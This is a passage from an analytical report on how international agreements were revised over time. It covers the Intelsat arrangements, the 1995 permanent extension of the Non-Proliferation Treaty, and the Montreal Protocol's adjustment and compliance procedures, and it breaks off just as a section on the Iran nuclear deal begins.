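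Under the new rules, a member planning its own international system had to consult the assembly, which would examine whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations, so the rules were weaker than they first appear. MacAskill and Hadshar say that the interim agreement had disallowed regional systems, but its text contains no such ban. It declares the aim of a single global system without providing for any others. The American government had enforced that aim through a policy in the *National Security Action Memoranda*, which limited its help with satellite technology and launches to uses consistent with the single system.

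### Why this revision happened

The duty to convene talks explains why negotiations began in 1969, but not why they ended in a real transfer of power. The United States could have attended every meeting, rejected every draft and kept its 1964 majority for as long as the deadlock lasted.

The conference's voting rule pushed the terms further from American preferences. MacAskill and Hadshar report that changes to the unresolved parts of the text needed a two-thirds majority at the final conference. If delegations voted as equals, as they normally do when states negotiate a treaty, the American quota gave the United States no extra votes, and the many small countries that had joined since 1964 had a great deal of influence.

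But a majority at the conference could not impose the result. The new agreement needed acceptance by two-thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could block the agreement, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block a Charter amendment. The conference's voting rule helps explain why the final terms differed from the American proposal, but not why the United States accepted them.

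Expected European technical progress probably influenced the 1971 terms more than anything Europe had yet achieved. The Europeans had no independent alternative when they negotiated. France and West Germany launched Europe's first communications satellite, Symphonie, in 1974 on an American rocket, and Europe's own launcher, Ariane, did not arrive until 1979. But the Europeans could point to projects in preparation, and everyone could see that American help with launches would matter less once Europe had a rocket.

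Europe also had commercial leverage. Much of the telephone traffic that made satellites profitable ran between the United States and Europe, so a system that drove the Europeans away would have lost revenue. This was already true in 1964, but by 1969 the members had ground stations and several years' experience with the service, so they were more capable partners and their criticism was more credible.

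The best explanation for American consent is that Washington had already obtained what it most wanted from control. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, it cared most about the early choice of satellites. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, because they could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations. Intelsat adopted that design and achieved global coverage in 1969. After that, a majority on the committee mattered less to the United States, while a long dispute could damage the system and the goodwill it was meant to earn. The 1967 proposal supports this view, since Washington made its first large concession before any conference could outvote it. But its concessions were limited, and the American draft of February 1969 still included the veto and Comsat's management.

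Intelsat thus avoided the worst form of the commitment problem. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have become weaker while it waited for the United States to disarm. Intelsat's weaker members gained technical information, experience and a share of the contracts during the interim, so they were better placed to insist on the promised revision when it came due.

### Control of a business

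Intelsat gave the United States control of a commercial service but very little power to punish states. A member that failed to pay for three months lost its rights, and the committee could later treat it as having withdrawn, though this second step was one of the fourteen matters on which the United States needed other votes. Control of access was the closest thing to a reserved enforcement right. Ground stations needed the committee's approval to use the satellites, and the American majority could decide individual approvals because they were not among the fourteen matters.

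Losing this control reduced the United States' influence and Comsat's business, but it did not expose the country to attack or sanctions. Members could also divide votes, contracts and revenue in small amounts, which made a compromise between 61% and equality possible.

The negotiations left military power largely untouched. In early 1964 the US Defense Department explored using the commercial satellites for military communications. European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military. The United States set up a separate defence satellite system, and the rules of the 1971 agreement did not cover separate systems built solely for national security.

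## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a 25-year term made permanent

Unlike the Intelsat agreements, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, dealt directly with military power. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and required every other party to do without them. Its first term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties had to decide how long to extend it. They made it permanent in return for promises about disarmament, which the five have only partly kept.

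### Who may have the bomb and who enforces the rule

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. A country that first tested a bomb later, such as India or Pakistan, can join only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

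The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and in exchange the treaty confirms their right to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both hold and conclude disarmament negotiations, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

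States without nuclear weapons gave up a capability at once, and inspectors could check that they had done so, while the five recognized nuclear powers agreed only to negotiate on disarmament.

The NPT has no clause on punishing violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, and its statute requires it to report violations to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Only the Council can order sanctions, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty each hold a veto there. The parties endorsed this route in the final document of their 2010 review conference, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) reproduces.

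The five are thus exempt from the ban and can veto its enforcement against anyone else. They voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, which each of them chooses, but nobody inspects their compliance with Article VI.

The vetoes also make enforcement against other states uncertain. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and the IAEA reported it to the Council the next month. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb.

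### What the parties could change

Article VIII makes the treaty extremely difficult to amend. Any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. But a majority of all the parties must then approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which now has 35 members. A majority that includes those same states must also ratify it before it takes effect. Even then, it binds only the parties that have ratified it, whereas an amendment to the UN Charter binds every member. The parties have never amended the NPT.

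The same article provides for a review conference five years after the treaty took effect, and for further conferences every five years if a majority of parties asks for them. These conferences cannot change the treaty. By custom they adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block an agreed result.

Article X gives each party a right to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It also required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of the parties would decide, and this was the only revision clause in the treaty under which the five nuclear-weapon states had no veto.

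However, the majority could decide only how long the treaty would last, not what it required. To get a deadline for disarmament, they needed either an amendment or a threat, such as refusing to agree to more than a short extension until the five nuclear-weapon states accepted a deadline. The treaty also has no default rule if no option wins a majority at the conference.

### Why American allies wanted an end date

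Neither superpower wanted the treaty to expire. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both had unlimited duration. *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes an American paper from February 1967 which predicted that states without nuclear weapons would object to an unlimited treaty that set no date for halting the arms race. The American paper expressed the hope that the review conference would answer this objection.

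Some of the strongest objections came from America's allies. In January 1967 a West German planning official told the Americans that the treaty could stop German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Italy worried about European political cooperation and the balance of power in its region. Its delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared an unlimited term to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Neutral Switzerland argued that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals, an argument that would dominate in 1995.

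Italy proposed a fixed term of unspecified length, after which the treaty would renew automatically except for states that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving so easy, and the superpowers' joint draft omitted Italy's exit provision and set a term of 25 years, roughly as long as the nuclear age had lasted. West Germany had wanted five to ten years. Tanzania complained that even 25 years would condemn developing countries to "comparative technological backwardness".

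By 1995 the allies no longer wanted the treaty to have an end date. The United States had supplied them with conventional arms and promised to defend them, and some took part in NATO's nuclear arrangements. Countries such as Germany had also come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. The allies' original fears fit Koremenos's account of a time limit as insurance, but other benefits had since made that insurance unnecessary. The governments that now wanted to use the clause belonged mostly to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, and their main complaint was the slow pace of disarmament.

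### The choice in 1995

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995 with 175 delegations. Two weeks earlier, South African officials, including du Preez, had briefed their deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, with a chart of the possible extensions. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) reproduces the chart. The options differed mainly in their default rules.

| Extension | What would happen at the end of each period |
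|---|---|
| Indefinite | There would be no periods and no further decision |
| One fixed period | The treaty would end |
| Successive periods, renewed automatically | The treaty would continue unless a majority stopped it |
| Successive periods, each needing approval | The treaty would lapse unless a majority renewed it |
| Successive periods with conditions | Review conferences would set and check conditions, such as progress on disarmament |

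States had submitted three formal proposals by the deadline of 5 May. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, more than the roughly 90 votes needed for a majority. Indonesia and 13 other states proposed successive periods of 25 years. Mexico's proposal tied the extension to disarmament measures.

Du Preez doubts that Canada's majority was solid. Diplomats from several non-aligned countries told his delegation privately that they had signed without instructions from home. He also cites two campaign groups that tallied delegations' positions from their speeches. They found 63 to 73 clearly in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension and about 92 undecided or preferring something else. A speech in the opening debate commits a government less than sponsoring a formal proposal does, so the count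 of 111 sponsors is probably the better guide to an open vote. A secret ballot might have gone differently, and delegations argued until 10 May over whether to hold one.

South Africa did the most to make a vote on extending the treaty unnecessary. It had dismantled its own small arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. In February 1995 its diplomats recommended extending the treaty for successive 15-year periods, each requiring a vote. At a briefing in April the foreign minister also preferred a limited extension, but Deputy President Thabo Mbeki insisted that the treaty was too important to risk. He proposed supporting an indefinite extension alongside a set of principles with moral weight, and told officials to draft the principles overnight.

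President Clinton had written to Nelson Mandela in February asking for South Africa's support. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, says pressure from the United States and other Western countries was one reason South Africa changed its position. Du Preez says he has found no evidence that this pressure influenced Mbeki. He is well placed to know what happened inside the ministry, but he is also defending his own delegation's best-known success.

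The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, used the South African draft as the basis for private talks among about 25 delegations. They settled on a text on 3 May, after 11 versions. Indonesia, South Africa and others insisted that the conference treat the extension and the disarmament principles as one package, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*.

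The Arab states also objected to being asked to renounce nuclear weapons forever while Israel, which had uninspected nuclear facilities, stayed outside the treaty. On 10 May the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling on every state in the region to join the NPT "without exception" and to work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference waived its 24-hour rule so it could adopt the text the next day. The resolution did not name Israel, an omission that Jordan regretted, though it accepted the result. Egypt and Syria stated for the record that they could not support an indefinite extension.

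### What the objectors obtained

On 11 May Dhanapala announced that a majority supported indefinite extension, so no vote was needed. He asked for objections, heard none, and declared the decisions adopted. Malaysia's delegate then denied that there was a consensus and said a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria's delegate thought several governments would have preferred 25-year periods "in their heart of hearts".

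The Acronym Institute estimates that without the accompanying decisions, as many as a third of the parties might have refused to accept indefinite extension. That would still have left nearly two-thirds in favour, and the treaty required only a simple majority. If Canada's count was right, the five could have got a permanent treaty without making the promises. They made them to avoid a divisive vote, which South Africa had warned would weaken the treaty. Iran's delegate said that day that the other decisions had been instrumental in avoiding a vote.

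He also called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Many non-nuclear states took this view, and pointed out that the conference had adopted the other decisions first. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies regarded each decision as independent. The text of the extension decision supports their reading. Its one operative sentence states that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely", and the preamble merely emphasises the other decisions, so the extension stands even if a promise is broken. *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on American policy at the conference, concludes that those who wanted to make extension conditional on disarmament were "decisively defeated". That is legally correct, although the objectors did win commitments more specific than Article VI.

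| Commitment in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 | The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force |
| Start negotiations at once on a ban on producing material for bombs | No treaty |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | Large American and Russian cuts, but their last treaty limiting arsenals expired in February 2026 |
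| Consider further assurances that states without nuclear weapons will not be attacked with them | No general treaty |
| Work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone, and Israel has not joined the NPT |
| Hold review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings beforehand | The meetings continue, with one delay, but the last agreed outcome was in 2010 |

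The test ban came closest to success. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and 28 of them had ratified by the review conference of 2000. But the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The 2000 conference produced stronger language than the one in 1995. Seven middle-sized countries, including South Africa, Mexico and Sweden, negotiated privately with the five nuclear-weapon states, which accepted thirteen practical steps. One was an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Another was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. The steps were political commitments, so breaking one had no legal consequence.

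### The reviews up to 2026

Review conferences had a mixed record even when the treaty still had an end date. They agreed on a final declaration in 1975 and 1985 but not in 1980 or 1990. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, counts 1995 as another success, but du Preez recalls that the review part of that conference failed and only the extension package survived. Since then the parties have agreed in 2000 and 2010 and failed to in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026.

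In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, although it had sponsored the 1995 resolution calling for such a zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

The most recent conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft to the delegations for adoption because he saw no consensus. He mentioned difficulties in several sections, but the main dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected to the removal of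 an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

Viet had already cut much of the text in trying to reach agreement. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the late draft no longer called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the arms treaty that had expired in February. It also no longer expressed concern about North Korea. Even if the parties had adopted the draft, the states without nuclear weapons would have gained little from it.

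Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such disputes. This might make it easier to agree on a final document. But promises about the Middle East helped secure the treaty's extension in 1995, so the Arab states would see dropping the region from the agenda as another broken promise. Du Preez blames governments' lack of commitment and thinks that changing the procedure again would not help.

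Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". It had no immediate legal effect, because a permanent treaty does not depend on successful reviews. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their status, and the other parties remain bound. The parties plan to complete the next review cycle in 2031.

### Whether extension gave away the weaker states' leverage

Malaysia's delegate warned in 1995 that indefinite extension would give the nuclear-weapon states a "carte blanche", and Nigeria's argued that it removed the urgency from disarmament talks. The timing of the five nuclear-weapon states' concessions is good evidence for their view. The Acronym Institute records that in the weeks before the conference, the five reaffirmed Article VI, the Security Council updated its assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and negotiators in Geneva agreed on a mandate for talks about bomb material.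 The test ban deadline followed at the conference. The five had a strong reason to make concessions that spring, because they needed other governments' support by a known date. They have not faced such a date since, and there has been no progress on several of the promises. Du Preez, whose government made the permanent extension possible, accepts that it eroded the leverage built into Article X.

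The number of nuclear warheads, however, grew over the 25 years in which the treaty had an end date and has fallen since. Malaysia's delegate told the conference that the two largest nuclear powers had gone from 38,700 warheads in 1970 to 40,000 in 1995, and the other three from 400 to almost 1,200, which raised the total from about 39,100 to about 41,200. In January 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241, about 70% fewer than in 1995, even though it included four countries that Malaysia had left out.

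Neither trend proves much about the extension. Stockpiles peaked at more than 60,000 in the 1980s and were already falling fast by 1995 because the Cold War was over. Most of the later cuts came from the United States and Russia giving up weapons they no longer needed. Still, the treaty's distant expiry date did not restrain the arms race in the 1970s and 1980s, and deep cuts were still possible after the treaty became permanent. These trends are a weaker guide to the future, since du Preez describes a new arms race and several nuclear states are expanding their arsenals.

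A better reason to doubt that the weaker states lost leverage is that they could hardly have used it. Their strongest threat was to let the treaty lapse, which would have released their neighbours from the ban and ended the inspections. South Africa's delegate said that his country's security would be severely jeopardised if the treaty were weakened. For most members the unequal treaty was better than none, and governments that doubted their neighbours' intentions had even less reason to let it lapse. The five nuclear powers could therefore expect most members to renew it whether or not disarmament had advanced.

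Du Preez adds that under a 25-year extension the parties would have faced another decision at the 2022 review conference, in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, and might have been unable to agree. But the 2022 conference failed because it needed consensus and Russia objected, while Article X would have required only a majority, which Russia could not have prevented. The danger was greater under the option that required a positive vote to continue the treaty, because a conference that reached no decision could then have ended it.

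Automatic renewal would have avoided most of that danger. The treaty would have continued by default, but the five would still have had to keep its critics from forming a majority at the end of each period. Malaysia's delegate defended 25-year periods on this ground, arguing that they would make the treaty permanent in effect while providing a regular legal occasion to judge the five's record. With periods that long, however, the occasion would have come only once in the three decades since 1995. Ten-year periods would have given the weaker states more of these occasions, but the five would also have had more reason to resist them.

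The weaker states therefore gave up some leverage, though probably not the power to make nuclear states dismantle weapons they wanted to keep. With a recurring deadline, they could have obtained more declarations and negotiating dates, and might have made it embarrassing for the nuclear states to abandon old ones.

Each party can still withdraw under Article X, and Du Preez fears that some may do so if the treaty loses its relevance for them. But a state that withdraws on its own attracts suspicion, and perhaps sanctions or an attack, which a majority voting at a conference would not.

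### A ban written without the five

States that wanted faster disarmament could not get it by amending the NPT, and every nuclear power could block stronger commitments at the reviews. In 2017, the states seeking disarmament negotiated a separate agreement at a UN conference that could decide by vote. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

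The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host those of another country. It has no privileged class of members. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them under a binding plan. The parties have set a ten-year limit for such plans. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and no state has a veto.

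The drafters of the new ban could write equal terms because the nuclear-armed countries, which had the most to lose, took no part in the negotiations. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join. As a result, nearly all the countries bound by the ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty expect it to work by making nuclear weapons less respectable, as earlier treaties did for chemical and biological weapons. That could take decades, and there is no sign of it yet, as several arsenals have grown since 2017. The ban also does not replace the NPT. Its parties have stayed in the older treaty, which is still the only one that commits all five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament.

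## The Montreal Protocol: limits that could be tightened by vote

Governments have never amended the NPT, but they have amended the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer five times since it opened for signature in September 1987. The parties have also tightened the protocol's limits at six of their meetings. They can tighten limits on chemicals already on the treaty's lists by adjustment, which doesn't require a new ratification.

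The protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. That ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Powerful states reserved less power for themselves here than in the UN Charter or the NPT, since none had a veto or a permanent exemption. But the largest consumers of CFCs had extra weight in votes, and countries with big markets could make it costly for others to stay out of the protocol.

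### The terms of 1987

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) organised the negotiations, and its *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) sets out the original terms. Each party had to freeze its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Producers faced similar limits on output. Halons, used in many fire extinguishers, were subject only to a freeze, starting in 1992.

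The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of all parties' consumption, decided otherwise. A government that opposed the cut therefore needed a large coalition to stop it, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment to the UN Charter by not ratifying it.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay each step by ten years if they stayed below that level. The parties also promised to help them obtain substitutes, but the text included no amounts. The allowance was generous for populous countries. China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990, so at 0.3 kg each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. China took part in the Montreal conference, India only observed, and neither signed. Both could make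 CFCs themselves, so they had a good alternative to joining, and by staying out they could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

### Trade measures against non-parties

Article 4 gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force in January 1989, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and industrialised parties could no longer subtract such exports when calculating their own consumption. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could be exempted from the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it was fully complying with the limits and had supplied data to prove it.

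Brack, who studied these measures, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the more important aim had been to bring in as many countries as possible or to stop producers from moving to countries without limits. Either way, the large economies held most of the practical power, because an exporter could ignore an import ban by a small country but not one by the United States, Japan and the European Community together.

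### How an adjustment works

Under Article 2, the parties can change the amount and timing of cuts in any listed chemical, including a cut to zero. The procedure has four steps.

1. Expert panels review the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. The parties must assess the limits at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
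3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort.
4. The treaty's depositary notifies the parties, and the new limits bind all of them six months later unless the decision sets another date.

A party that loses the vote is still bound, and the treaty allows no reservations. To escape the limits, the party must withdraw, which takes a year's notice and is possible only after four years under them. Some draft AI treaties also contain adjustment clauses.

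Adding a chemical to the lists is harder. The 1987 text was unclear because one paragraph referred the parties to an amendment procedure that requires ratification, while the next let their decision take effect after a two-thirds vote. The parties deleted the second provision in 1990. Since then, adding a chemical has required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. No single state can block such an amendment, whereas each of the five nuclear powers can block an amendment to the NPT.

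### The change of voting rule

UNEP's *Article 2* originally required a two-thirds vote for adjustments, and the parties in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States and the European Community together accounted for more than half, so they could block any adjustment if they acted together. They also had to join for the treaty to take effect, because it needed ratification by states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

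In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to drop the consumption requirement. The replacement rule, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), still requires a two-thirds vote, but it also requires a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the industrialised countries voting. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, regardless of how much its members consume.

The large consumers lost less by this change than they seemed to. The old rule did not fix a year for measuring consumption. As industrialised countries phased out CFCs, their share would have fallen towards zero, and developing countries, allowed to continue for another ten years, would have held nearly all the weight. Industrialised countries would therefore have lost their veto by complying with the protocol, whereas the new rule gave them a lasting one as a group.

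The requirement for a majority of developing countries benefited them most when they were a minority or a modest majority of the parties. They now make up about three-quarters of the 198 parties. If every party votes, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the total. Industrialised countries can supply at most a quarter, so at least five-twelfths must come from developing countries. That is about 56% of developing countries, so the requirement for a majority of them has no further effect. Half of the industrialised countries, about an eighth of the parties, can still block an adjustment.

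### The fund that brought in India and China

The London meeting also replaced the vague promise of help with a Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into it according to the scale used for UN dues, and it covers the agreed extra costs of compliance for developing countries. An executive committee balanced between the two groups runs the fund, and the parties settle disputes over it by the same double majority. The United States had resisted a new fund because it might set a precedent for climate talks, so the amendment states that the arrangement does not prejudge future arrangements for other environmental problems.

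India and China had made clear that they would not join without such help. The donors set the fund at $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money explains their consent better than the prospect of later revision does, because the donors raised the offer specifically for these two countries and both joined soon afterwards. The trade measures also gave them a reason to join, though both had large home markets and could have withstood exclusion better than most countries.

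The amendment also linked the two sides' duties in a way that has no equivalent in the NPT. Under its version of Article 5, a developing country's capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology it receives. A country that cannot meet its limits because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered the matter.

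Donors have to renew the promise every three years. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), they provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the next three years would require $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026. That would be a 28% cut, but the figure may be a misprint, since it has the same digits as the previous total.

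### What the revisions achieved

The parties made the limits on CFCs much stricter within five years.

| Agreed | CFC limits for industrialised countries, compared with 1986 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Original treaty |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | Adjustment |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Adjustment |

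UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) contains the London adjustments, which also ended the use of halons by 2000 except where no adequate alternative existed. The adjustments set the new dates for the original CFCs and halons, while the London Amendment covered newly listed chemicals, such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, wrongly credits the CFC phase-out to the amendment. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, less than nine months after the meeting, but the amendment needed 20 ratifications and entered into force only in August 1992.

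Further adjustments followed in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, though the 2018 one slightly widened the permitted uses of some chemicals. The parties also adopted amendments in 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned gases. HFCs don't harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. By September 2026, almost ten years after the amendment's adoption, 174 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). The amendment doesn't bind the other 24, whereas an adjustment would have.

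Countries have phased out about 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). American government scientists have since given a slightly later estimate for Antarctica, the 2070s, in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because weather affects it so much. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, and a year later an unusually strong polar vortex made it the largest in a decade. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica is a steadier measure. It has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to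 IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

### Why the parties kept tightening the limits

The adjustment procedure saved time and prevented legislatures from delaying cuts their governments had accepted. But it does not explain why governments wanted stricter limits. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the possibility of a vote can have mattered only as a threat. All parties eventually ratified the first four amendments, which suggests that they would have accepted the CFC cuts by amendment too, but later.

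New evidence made governments more willing to tighten the limits. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 but had not settled its cause when the parties met in Montreal. By early 1988 they had strong evidence that CFCs were responsible.

Industry support probably mattered as much. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, according to an OECD paper on the treaty's background, so American producers had already lost part of their market and preferred limits that also applied to foreign competitors. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Because there were so few producers, governments could monitor production fairly easily, and decisions by a few companies could change the whole market.

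The limits also cost little compared with the damage they prevented. An American government analysis from the time estimated that the 1987 limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over a trillion dollars, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. A state that would gain from cutting alone has little reason to break its promise, so the commitment problem that ruined the Baruch Plan hardly arose between the large consumers.

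These advantages were partly a result of the treaty. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, in which modest first cuts built enough confidence for larger ones. *Climate action whose time is here* (2026), an opinion article in The New Indian Express that recalls his remark, argues that binding schedules gave companies the confidence to invest in substitutes. Tolba had an interest in the treaty's reputation, but the timing fits his account. DuPont had known about possible substitutes for years but committed to replacing CFCs only after governments agreed to halve their use.

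The treaty's less successful areas offer a rough test of its procedures, because the same procedures apply to chemicals with good and bad substitutes. Farmers found the pesticide methyl bromide hard to replace, and the parties granted exemptions for years after its official end date in industrialised countries. The London Amendment excluded chemicals used as raw materials for other products from the definition of production, and the parties have struggled to limit these uses. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on UN environmental talks, records that a group discussing them failed to agree in November 2025. When the parties were willing to act, the procedure therefore seems to have produced binding limits quickly, and the early limits encouraged the search for substitutes. Where substitutes remained poor or costly, the parties used the same rules to allow exceptions or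 could not agree on limits.

### Non-compliance and the illegal CFC-11

The 1987 treaty left penalties to later meetings. The parties adopted a provisional procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. A party can report itself or another party, and the secretariat can raise a case. A committee of ten parties investigates and looks for an amicable solution. The full meeting can then offer help, issue a warning, or suspend rights under the treaty, including trade and access to the fund.

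Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it said it could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Despite Russia's objections, the parties restricted its CFC exports and tied international aid to its progress. Russia closed its CFC plants in 2000 with donors' money. It could have vetoed such a decision on the Security Council. Most cases are more routine. The parties adopted nine compliance decisions at their November 2025 meeting alone.

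The more serious test involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and China had received money from the fund to close its plants. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Soon after, the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

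China inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and improved its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The parties asked for more research and better reporting, but never formally found China in non-compliance. The quick fall is good evidence that exposure and Chinese policing worked, but not that the parties would have penalized China if its government had refused to act.

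National reports had missed the violation for about five years, and scientists found it only because they were measuring the air independently. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, an industrial by-product and powerful greenhouse gas, now also don't match the emissions that governments report. IISD, the research institute that publishes the bulletin, describes the discrepancies between monitoring and reporting as one of the more contentious subjects of the 2025 meeting.

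## The Iran nuclear deal: sanctions that one state could restore

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. A single participating state could trigger snapback, which would restore the sanctions without the Council's agreement, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol have to decide together whether to penalise a violator. The right to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it seven weeks before then, and the Council's permanent members still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

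### What Iran accepted, and for how long

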